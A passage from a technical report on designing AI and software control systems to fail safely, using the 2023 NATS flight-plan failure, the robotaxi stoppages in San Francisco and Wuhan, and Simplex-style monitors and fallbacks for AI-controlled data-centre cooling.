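NATS checked radar recordings, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety incident caused by the failure. This is good evidence that stopping the system, entering plans by hand and restricting traffic kept aircraft safe that day, but it does not show that the whole system had to stop, since only one flight's data was in doubt.

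About 5,600 flights operated in British airspace that day, roughly a quarter fewer than NATS had forecast. About 575 of them were late, by almost two hours on average. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers and that delays of more than three hours affected another 95,000. Some people did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million and found that airlines bore most of it. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets, so it had a fairly weak financial reason to prevent this kind of failure.

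Some passengers also suffered physically. The panel described a disabled woman stranded in Portugal whose airline repeatedly refused her a wheelchair at the airport. She arrived home in considerable pain and had not fully recovered several months later. Other passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. NATS acknowledged that reducing the risk to aircraft had moved some of the risk to people on the ground. The same can happen when a water plant stops to avoid supplying unsafe water, because households are then left without water.

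The CAA had not audited the introduction of FPRSA-R in 2018 or later changes to it, largely because it considered them unlikely to threaten safety. Regulators can therefore scrutinise a fail-safe design less because its failures are safe. The CAA panel recommended that, when choosing systems to audit, the regulator also consider how much air traffic could continue if the system failed.

### Setting aside the one bad plan

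FPRSA-R could instead have removed the Paris plan from the queue, alerted a member of staff and continued with the next one. The aircraft was not due in British airspace for another four hours, which was ample time to enter one plan by hand. In normal operation, staff already corrected the few plans that the automatic system rejected. But FPRSA-R had no way to reject a plan with an error that its programmers had not provided for.

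NATS defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many, so continuing might have been unsafe. The software also could not pass the plan to staff, because the error had interrupted the checks that would have released it from the queue. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages often amend earlier ones, so if the system lost a plan, later updates to that plan might become corrupted.

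These are reasons to design the rejection carefully, but they don't justify stopping everything. The system could continue after one rejection and stop only after several in quick succession. It could also hold any later messages about the same flight until a person dealt with the original plan. The queue problem came from how the software was written, and a different program could avoid it. In its preliminary report, NATS conceded that removing the message would have been a better way to handle this particular error. The CAA panel discussed the matter with NATS at length and still concluded that the design should have done more to isolate data that could stop the system, for example by quarantining it.

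A test in June 2024 strengthened the panel's case. A NATS engineer recreated the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R and gave it the Paris plan. The old version set the plan aside for manual processing and kept running, because it contained a check for routes whose exit came before their entry. Frequentis Comsoft had dropped the check in 2021, when it rewrote much of the route-matching code for a change to the airspace that NATS manages from Prestwick in Scotland. NATS had not known that the check existed. Its acceptance tests for the new version used more than 400,000 flight plans, but none had the combination of conditions that would have shown the check was missing.

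So FPRSA-R could have isolated this plan during its first three years in service. But the old check caught only one kind of error, and the fix NATS installed in September 2023 also targeted this specific error. The CAA said in 2024 that it would work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R could keep running through unforeseen errors. This would require a general rule for setting aside any plan the software cannot process.

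The panel recommended that NATS review its policy on software diversity and explain which systems have it and which do not, but did not tell NATS to install a different program on the backup. It also asked NATS to review how it checks software, to match the availability of skilled engineers to air traffic demand, and to find ways of keeping more airspace capacity during a failure.

The panel accepted that manual entry could not replace FPRSA-R. NATS had estimated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could provide 80% of its capacity in the busiest seven months. Over five years that would cost about £54 million, less than this one failure did. But NATS expected so much manual entry to cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. Automatically isolating a bad flight plan would avoid the expense and most of the manual entry.

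### The same input to two AI controllers

Two copies of one AI model would probably fail together on the same input, as the two FPRSA-R systems did. Some AI models choose among possible outputs partly at random, so the second copy might occasionally avoid the failure, but an operator can't rely on that. The NATS case shows that a backup with its own room, power supply and data feed can still stop within seconds of the primary, but it is a single failure of conventional software and doesn't indicate how often this would happen with AI.

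FPRSA-R at least stopped and raised an alarm when it reached an impossible result. An AI controller that issued a plausible but wrong command would keep running, so its backup would have no signal to take over. A conventional check on the output, like the one FPRSA-R lost in 2021, could catch some of these commands.

When a controller stops, the switching equipment should also hold back the last input instead of passing it straight to an identical backup. This is fairly easy when the inputs are separate items, as flight plans are, but a pump controller receives a continuous stream of readings about one process. It can skip a single corrupt pressure reading and keep the pump at its current speed for a few seconds. If the gauge has failed, every later reading will be bad, and the controller must either use a second gauge or hand over to a fallback controller that can work without a gauge.

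Many AI controllers also base each decision on a record of recent readings. If the backup loads that record from the primary, it will receive the bad reading again, much as FPRSA-R kept receiving the Paris plan. Engineers would have to remove the reading from the record before the backup starts, or give the backup its own record.

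## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in the road: San Francisco and Wuhan

The two systems that stopped at NATS ran conventional software. Robotaxis are driven by AI, and hundreds of them can fail together in a similar way. On one evening in San Francisco and another in Wuhan, many stopped in the road at about the same time. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car, but when a whole fleet stops at once, it blocks the streets for everyone else, including ambulances.

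### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition. The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. A trip may have to end because the driving system has failed or the car has left the conditions it can handle.

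This definition does not specify where the car stops. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes two outcomes. The car leaves the traffic lane and parks if it can still steer, brake and detect obstacles well enough to do so, and otherwise it has to stop in its path. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, gave no criteria for when each outcome is acceptable. A later international standard, ISO (2024), lists stopping in the traffic lane as one way to reach a minimal risk condition.

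In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the concept needs a minimum standard below which a stop does not count. He had earlier described a possible hierarchy of stopping places in a post for Stanford CIS (2022), ranging from stopping on the spot, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department.

Smith's argument depends on the difference between level 3 and level 4 automation. A level 3 car may hand control to a person when it meets something it can't handle, but a level 4 car must cope without one as long as it stays within its intended conditions. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver would not. The company that runs it could not then present the pause as a safe stop.

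A floor would help cars that can still drive, and nearly all the cars that stopped in San Francisco could still drive. It would not help a car that has lost its steering, because that car has to stop where it is.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, the company told one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

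The AI that drives these cars treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes it also sends a confirmation request to remote assistance, a team of people who check whether it is safe to go. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they give advice, which the driving system can use or reject, and do not drive the car. But the car waits at the junction until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

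The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo says they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers took longer, some cars stood waiting at junctions, and traffic built up behind them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the rest by hand, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion or erratic drivers, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way.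 Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would therefore not give a failure rate for dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing prepared with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, describes the effect on the city's emergency services. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual. They also had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and spent most of the total two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

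A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. In seven cases, cars blocked buses or other public transport, once for 41 minutes.

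The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the count too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

### When requests outnumber answers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Sharing staff this way is economical as long as the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once.

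None of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey disclosed how often its remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate how large a surge the staff could absorb, so the figures in the following example are invented.

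Suppose 20 remote staff serve one city and each answers one request a minute, for a total of 1,200 an hour. The hourly number of requests is the number of moving cars multiplied by the requests each car sends per hour. Any queue is short and soon clears while requests stay below 1,200 an hour, but above that the backlog grows every hour by the difference.

| Illustrative case | Requests per hour at the start | Initial growth of backlog per hour | Cars waiting once the backlog levels off |
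|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, normal day (1 request per car per hour) | 800 | None | Almost none |
| 800 cars, blackout (2 requests per car per hour) | 1,600 | 400 | 200 |
| 1,600 cars, normal day | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,600 cars, blackout | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The backlog levels off because a car waiting at one junction cannot send a request from the next. With 800 cars in a blackout, this happens when 200 are waiting, because the other 600 then send 1,200 requests an hour, the same rate at which requests are answered. By that point, each request takes ten minutes to answer and a quarter of the fleet is stopped in the road.

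In this example, 20 people can keep only 600 cars moving through a blackout, and every car beyond that waits. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 without hiring more staff therefore raises the number of waiting cars from 200 to 1,000. A company that tested its procedures with a small fleet during a small outage could easily miss this effect.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests from the 800 cars fell back to the normal rate, the staff would need about 24 minutes to clear the 200 requests already waiting. In San Francisco, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars on their way to a depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

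Seven more staff would be enough to prevent the backlog for 800 cars in the example, but a real surge might be much larger than a doubling. The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car first doesn't get it moving, so staff need to know which cars are blocking the rest. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse.

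### Waymo's changes and the city's demands

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing that the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example above, keeping requests at their normal rate would prevent the backlog without extra staff.

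But this remedy mainly addresses the trigger from December, much as NATS's first fix addressed one kind of flight-plan error. After an earthquake, cars might send requests about rubble, broken water mains and people in the road. The blackout message also has to reach the cars, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

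Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as trouble began. The timing supports this view, since Waymo had detected dark traffic signals from noon and took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. But the software had a design weakness, because a car with a pending request had no other way to proceed when the answer was late.

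In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. At the March hearing, however, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, conceded that the company "did not perform well" that day, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported. Waymo also told the hearing that the surge had delayed answers on the emergency hotline, so the same event held up both the cars that needed help and the dispatchers trying to get them moved.

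The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and exercises to test them. It has also asked for data on where cars stop and for how long. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would increase its capacity, according to SFCTA. Without that information, a city cannot check whether a company could handle the next surge. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Reuters that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

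### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose largest fully driverless operation in China is in Wuhan. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police there began to receive reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers did not want to get out in heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

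Passengers had mixed success in getting help. One waited ten minutes after the car's screen showed that staff should arrive in five. This passenger then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

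The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause, which does not identify what failed. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform. This would explain why so many cars stopped together, and the agent who answered the SOS call also mentioned a network fault. But the commentary cites no investigation or named source. A city transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

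If a lost connection was the cause, Wuhan had a harder problem than San Francisco. Remote staff can eventually work through a queue of cars waiting for help, but adding staff does not help cars that have lost their connection.

China then stopped issuing new permits for level 4 cars, according to unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg report that The Star published as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to another city, but Baidu's rivals kept their existing services running. Reuters could not immediately verify the halt. In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisations had resumed.

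Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stayed suspended for about four months and resumed in August in a few outlying districts. People could manage without it because they had other ways to travel.

### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for a city

Assessing each robotaxi by itself would miss the harm that several can do together when they stop in the road. Other drivers can usually go around a single stopped car, and a recovery crew can reach it. When many cars stop, they may also block the detours, and the recovery crews have to drive through the same traffic. Two stopped cars on the only two routes to a hospital do more harm than two on quiet side streets.

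The cars also tend to stop at the same time, because they run similar software, meet the same conditions and rely on the same staff. That makes a blackout or a network fault a common-cause failure for the whole fleet. A power grid can have a similar problem when many pieces of equipment disconnect at once to protect themselves. A blackout also increases the need for ambulances and fire engines, so the cars are most likely to stop when those vehicles most need clear roads.

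The grace-time test gives different results for different people. A passenger in a stopped robotaxi may be safe for an hour, while a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it may have only minutes. A fleet operator deciding whether stopping is an acceptable default has to use the shortest grace time of anyone the stop affects.

### Continuing without remote help

To manage without remote help, a fleet needs a time limit on every request for it. If no answer arrives within, say, 30 seconds, the car should cross slowly if its own sensors show a clear path, and otherwise move to a place where it blocks nobody. It has to store a map of such places and be able to reach them without a network connection. This would be degraded operation, since passengers might have to get out early, but the road would stay open.

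The remote confirmation checks exist because the AI may misjudge a junction, so removing them could replace some delays with collisions. Waymo's published total of 7,000 crossings does not separate those with remote confirmation from those without, so it gives little indication of how safely the cars would cross alone. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) accepts that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but argues for rethinking minimal risk conditions. When a car is unsure about a junction, pulling over before reaching it is often better than waiting in the lane or crossing.

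Under a new Chinese standard, from July 2027 a level 4 car that cannot continue should try to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, as one of the standard's drafters explained in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). This is close to the minimum that Smith wants. According to the July commentary on the Wuhan stops, a late draft also required cars to handle a poor connection or the loss of remote assistance with their onboard systems.

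Shanghai measures that took effect in October 2026 require companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. Each car must also have its own remote safety officer, or share one with up to two other cars if the authorities approve. Waymo has about 43 cars for each person on duty, although the jobs differ and not every car is on the road at once. The Shanghai ratio would make a backlog much less likely, but it would remove much of the saving from driverless taxis and would not help cars that had lost their connection.

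Some cars will still stop in the wrong place, so operators also need fleet-wide limits. They could run only as many cars as their remote staff can support during a surge, and suspend new trips when the queue of cars waiting for help passes a set length. The emergency hotline needs its own staff, who stay on it even when the cars need help. Firefighters also need a quick way to move a car themselves. In San Francisco, they may have to try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker, and take the wheel only after the company releases control.

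An operator could test this by cutting the remote connection to part of its fleet on a quiet night, with safety drivers on board, and counting how many cars get out of the road by themselves.

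## Data-centre cooling: conventional control behind an AI

A data centre's cooling plant, unlike a robotaxi, usually has a simpler system that can take over when its AI fails. Conventional controllers ran the pumps, fans and chillers long before anyone connected an AI to them, and they can stay in place as a backup. They may have to take over quickly, because the servers keep producing heat and a full hall without cooling can overheat within minutes. The cooling therefore has to be fail-operational, although the AI itself can be allowed to stop.

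### Google's cooling controller

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling plant in Google's data centres. Staff checked the recommendations and applied them by hand. They found this too much work, so the developers let the AI control the plant directly. By August 2018 it was running the cooling at several sites under staff supervision, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

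Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors over a cloud connection. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discarded any combination that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' safety limits, and sent the best remaining one to the data centre. The local control system there checked the settings against its own limits before applying them.

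Staff could end AI control at any time, and the plant then went back to its ordinary on-site rules. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a "neutral state". Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, which gave up some possible savings. Even so, at launch the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and nine months later it used about 30% less.

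A later trial tested a similar AI against a conventional controller more rigorously. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, let it run the chillers, the machines that cool the water, at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 limits on its commands. It then predicted whether each one would keep the plant within 24 further limits on measured values such as temperatures. A combination passed only if

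*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the average prediction of several neural networks, *σ* is the amount by which they disagree, *u* is the limit and *α* sets how cautious the AI should be. Suppose the limit is 10 °C and the networks predict 9.6 °C on average, with a spread of 0.3 °C. The combination passes if *α* is 1, because the sum is 9.9 °C, and fails if *α* is 2, because the sum is 10.2 °C. The AI usually chose the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and the building's own control system could still alter the command before it reached the equipment.

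The limits were difficult to write down. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every one in mathematical form. Some of their limits conflicted, and at times no action was permitted. An operator has to decide in advance what the plant should do in those cases, and returning to the conventional controller is the obvious choice.

The AI and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is stronger, because engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand and both controllers ran in similar weather. The conventional controller was also the fallback, and running it every other day showed that it still worked.

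### When the AI or its connection drops out

An AI of this kind mostly sends set points, which simpler controllers in the equipment maintain, so losing the AI does not stop the pumps. If the connection breaks, a chiller can go on cooling its water to the last temperature the AI set. That temperature suited the weather and server load at the time, but it becomes less suitable as they change. The plant therefore needs a timeout, after which the conventional controller chooses the set points again.

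Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling, describes such an arrangement in *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024). The AI and the plant exchange regular "heartbeat" signals, and the plant returns to local control if the connection fails or the software detects a drifting sensor, wrongly configured limits or a cyberattack. The conventional program stays installed as the fallback, and staff have a manual override. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for how long a handover takes or how often one has failed.

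Phaidra's current AI for chiller plants also works through the plant's existing control system. Phaidra says the AI adjusts the number of chillers running, water temperatures and pressures, among other things. In March 2026, Phaidra announced a method it had developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the data-centre company CoreWeave for managing liquid cooling with AI agents.

Some newer systems control the equipment more directly. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI control of the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre. The AI cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21% without breaking any safety limit in 2,000 hours of experiments. If such an AI stopped sending commands and the fans kept their last speed, the cooling would not respond to a rise in server load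 until a local controller took over, so the timeout for that takeover would have to be short.

The 2,000 hours are encouraging, but by the same calculation as for aircraft, they show with 95% confidence only that violations happen less than about once every 670 hours, or once a month. Zhan and colleagues also note that most data centres still use conventional controllers, which staff tune by hand and run cautiously to prevent overheating. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a way to train an AI on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real data centre, so that training doesn't put servers at risk. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), reports that predictive models now help to tune cooling at very large sites, but that researchers rarely connect accurate predictions to actual energy savings.

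If the supplier withdraws the AI, the operator loses the energy savings but keeps the cooling, as long as the conventional controller can carry the full load. Official guidance also favours keeping a way to return to automation without AI. It is harder to ensure that the plant is in a condition the conventional controller can handle when it takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha, a computer scientist now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, introduced a general design for this problem called the Simplex architecture. Engineers originally used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the process, although nobody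 has proved it safe. A safe controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor watches the process and switches to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the process safe.

Google's local checks compared each proposed setting with fixed limits. A Simplex monitor instead has to check whether the fallback could still recover the plant after a command is carried out. A command can be within every fixed limit and still make recovery impossible. For example, switching off a spare chiller on a cool morning may not break any limit, but it leaves less cooling available if another chiller fails an hour later.

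The states from which the fallback controller can still keep the process within its limits form the recoverable set. Let *S* be the set of all states within the limits, and let *F*(*x*, *t*) be the state of the plant *t* minutes after the monitor calls on the fallback in state *x*. The time the fallback needs to start counts as part of *t*. The recoverable set is then

*R* = { *x* : *F*(*x*, *t*) is in *S* for every *t* ≥ 0 }.

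*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea, the control-invariant set. From any state in such a set, at least one command keeps the vehicle inside it. The recoverable set is stricter because the rescue must use only commands that this particular fallback would issue.

A monitor that checks the plant at intervals must also allow for what the AI could do before the next check. Let *N*(*x*) be every state that the plant could reach by then with the AI in control. The switching rule is

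leave the AI in control only if every state in *N*(*x*) is in *R*; otherwise, switch now.

### A worked example

Suppose a server hall must stay below 32 °C and warms by 0.5 °C a minute without cooling. The fallback needs four minutes to start, and the monitor checks the temperature once a minute. For simplicity, assume that the hall stops warming as soon as the fallback is running, and that no command from the AI can heat it faster than a complete loss of cooling would.

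The hall warms by 2 °C while the fallback starts, so it is recoverable only below 30 °C. It can warm by another 0.5 °C before the next check, so the monitor has to switch by

32 − 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 29.5 °C.

If the hall is at 29.4 °C during a check, the monitor can leave the AI in control. If the cooling fails just then, the hall will be at 29.9 °C at the next check, when the monitor switches away from the AI, and will peak at 31.9 °C. If the monitor left the AI in control at 29.6 °C, the same failure would bring the hall to 30.1 °C by the next check and to a peak of 32.1 °C. This is the grace-time test expressed as a temperature. At 29.5 °C the hall has five minutes left, and detection and handover take all five.

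If the fallback takes 10 minutes to start, the monitor has to switch to it by the time the hall reaches 26.5 °C. With the old threshold of 29.5 °C, the hall would pass 32 °C five minutes after the switch and reach 34.5 °C before cooling resumed. The table shows how start-up time affects a hall that normally runs at 24 °C.

| Fallback start-up time | Hall recoverable below | Monitor switches at | Time without cooling before the switch, starting at 24 °C |
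|---|---|---|---|
| None (already running) | 32 °C | 31.5 °C | 15 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 30 °C | 29.5 °C | 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 27 °C | 26.5 °C | 5 minutes |
| 16 minutes | 24 °C | 23.5 °C | The rule never allows the AI to run |

The switching temperature also depends on how often the monitor checks. If it checked only every five minutes, as often as Google's AI adjusted the plant, it would have to switch to the four-minute fallback at 27.5 °C.

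Data centres built for AI leave less time for a fallback to take over. Phaidra explains that the servers in these sites work in step, so they produce their peak heat together, whereas a traditional site's many tenants are busy at different times. Spare equipment also reduces profit. If a dense hall warmed by 2 °C a minute, even the four-minute fallback would have to start at 22 °C. An operator who wanted to run that hall at 24 °C would need standby cooling already running, or a tank of chilled water to cover the start-up.

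### Two controllers on one chip

The monitor in a cooling plant has minutes to act, but it has only milliseconds on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on one, with a small neural network as the high-performance controller and a standard linear controller as the fallback. The pendulum's state *x* consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they are changing. The monitor combined these into an instability index, *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a matrix calculated from a model of the pendulum. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced, and any state with an index below 1 should be recoverable.

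When someone pushed the pole, the neural network drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole. Once the index had fallen below 0.1, the monitor gave control back to the network. The wide gap between the two thresholds stopped the system from switching back and forth between the network and the fallback.

Both controllers ran on one chip under a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran under Linux in one virtual machine. The monitor and the fallback ran in the other, which alone controlled the motor. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's output was late, so it served as a watchdog too. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete exchange between the two machines took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

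The same team built a small rover that drove itself along a corridor. As the rover approached a wall or an obstacle, the fallback first capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. In a simulated cyberattack, the researchers doubled the neural network's maximum speed to 2 metres a second. The fallback capped the speed where necessary, and the rover still completed the course without an emergency stop. A cooling plant's fallback could respond in similar steps, first restricting the AI's set points and taking over only if the temperature kept rising.

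These experiments show that the switching works on real equipment, but the neural networks were small (the pendulum's had only 769 parameters) and the researchers chose the faults. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that setting up the hypervisor takes specialised knowledge, and that dividing the rover's sensors and ports between the two machines took several attempts.

### Sensors that both controllers share

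A Simplex system can fail if the AI, the monitor and the fallback all use the same faulty sensor. In the worked example, a thermometer that reads 3 °C low would show 29.5 °C when the hall was already at 32.5 °C. The monitor would switch to the fallback too late, and the fallback would then control the hall using the same wrong reading. Air France 447's pilots had a similar problem when the fault that disconnected the autopilot also affected their instruments.

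Luo and colleagues found this kind of drift at their sites. When only one chiller was running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the pipe downstream should have shown nearly the same temperature, but their readings sometimes differed. The AI learned to compensate for some of these errors, but a conventional controller that takes over from it has to use the uncorrected readings. Recalibrating the sensors then shifted the data abruptly, which can disrupt an AI that has learned from the old values.

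Phaidra hands over to local control when a sensor drifts. This protects the plant from an AI acting on bad data, but only if the local controller has a better source. The monitor should have at least one thermometer of its own, preferably of a different make and on a separate circuit. It can also compare readings that should agree, as Luo and colleagues did with the two water temperatures. The switching rule can include an extra margin for a known error. If the thermometers may read up to 1 °C low, the threshold in the example falls from 29.5 to 28.5 °C.

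Nesti and colleagues partly separated the rover's sensors. Only the neural network's side received camera images, but both sides used laser distance measurements. A faulty laser scanner could therefore still have given both sides wrong distances, and the researchers recommend adding a module to detect sensor faults.

### A monitor that fails

The monitor can crash, or it can leave the AI in control until the fallback can no longer rescue the plant. Proofs that a Simplex system is safe usually assume that neither happens. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) extends the design. Its proof that the older version is safe sets the probability of a fault in the safety layer to zero, and assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles do not move. The proof therefore makes safety depend on the monitor instead of the AI, which is useful only because a monitor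 can be much simpler.

The pendulum's monitor was very simple and calculated the instability index in less than half a microsecond. But its boundary came from an approximate model, and a wrong boundary could let the pendulum fall. The researchers repeatedly tested points along the boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered from all of them, although the researchers acknowledge that such sampling cannot guarantee safety. They also left out the prediction of the next state that the full switching rule requires, because computing time was limited and their boundary was already cautious, but they advise other designers to include it.

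A crash is easier to handle than a wrong boundary. The AI's commands should reach the plant only while the monitor actively permits them, so that the fallback takes over if the monitor loses power, much as a shutdown valve closes when its signal disappears. This requires the fallback to run on separate hardware. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the hypervisor protected the fallback from faulty or hostile software on the AI's side, but a chip failure would have disabled both controllers and the monitor.

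Designers often give control equipment less attention than the machines it runs. Stein and Gill, engineers on committees of ASHRAE, the American professional society for heating and cooling, report general agreement that a high-reliability data centre needs spare pumps and chillers, but far less agreement about spare controls. Yet they have seen poor controls cause major cooling failures. A monitor can itself break, so staff need to test it on a schedule, for instance by feeding it a false high temperature and confirming that the plant changes over.

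### Plants that the fallback cannot rescue

An AI that saves energy tends to use up the margin that the fallback relies on. Suppose the hall in the worked example is at 28 °C with two chillers running, and the fallback can take over in four minutes. The AI calculates that one chiller is enough and switches the other off. The fallback now needs 10 minutes because it has to restart that chiller. This lowers the switching threshold from 29.5 to 26.5 °C, so the hall, still at 28 °C, is already too warm for the fallback to take over in time.

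A monitor that measures only temperature would miss this. The state *x* has to include everything that affects recovery, such as which chillers are running, how much chilled water is stored and how heavily the servers are loaded. The monitor also has to check the consequences of a command before the plant carries it out. It would block the command to switch off the second chiller, because the plant would no longer be recoverable afterwards.

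Operators can also keep the AI well inside the recoverable set from the start, as Google did with its narrower range. Phaidra also begins with tight limits, but loosens them as staff gain confidence. It advertises that its AI lets the liquid cooling in AI data centres run at significantly higher temperatures. Looser limits and higher temperatures can save energy but can also reduce the time available for a handover, so the operator should recalculate the switching threshold after each change.

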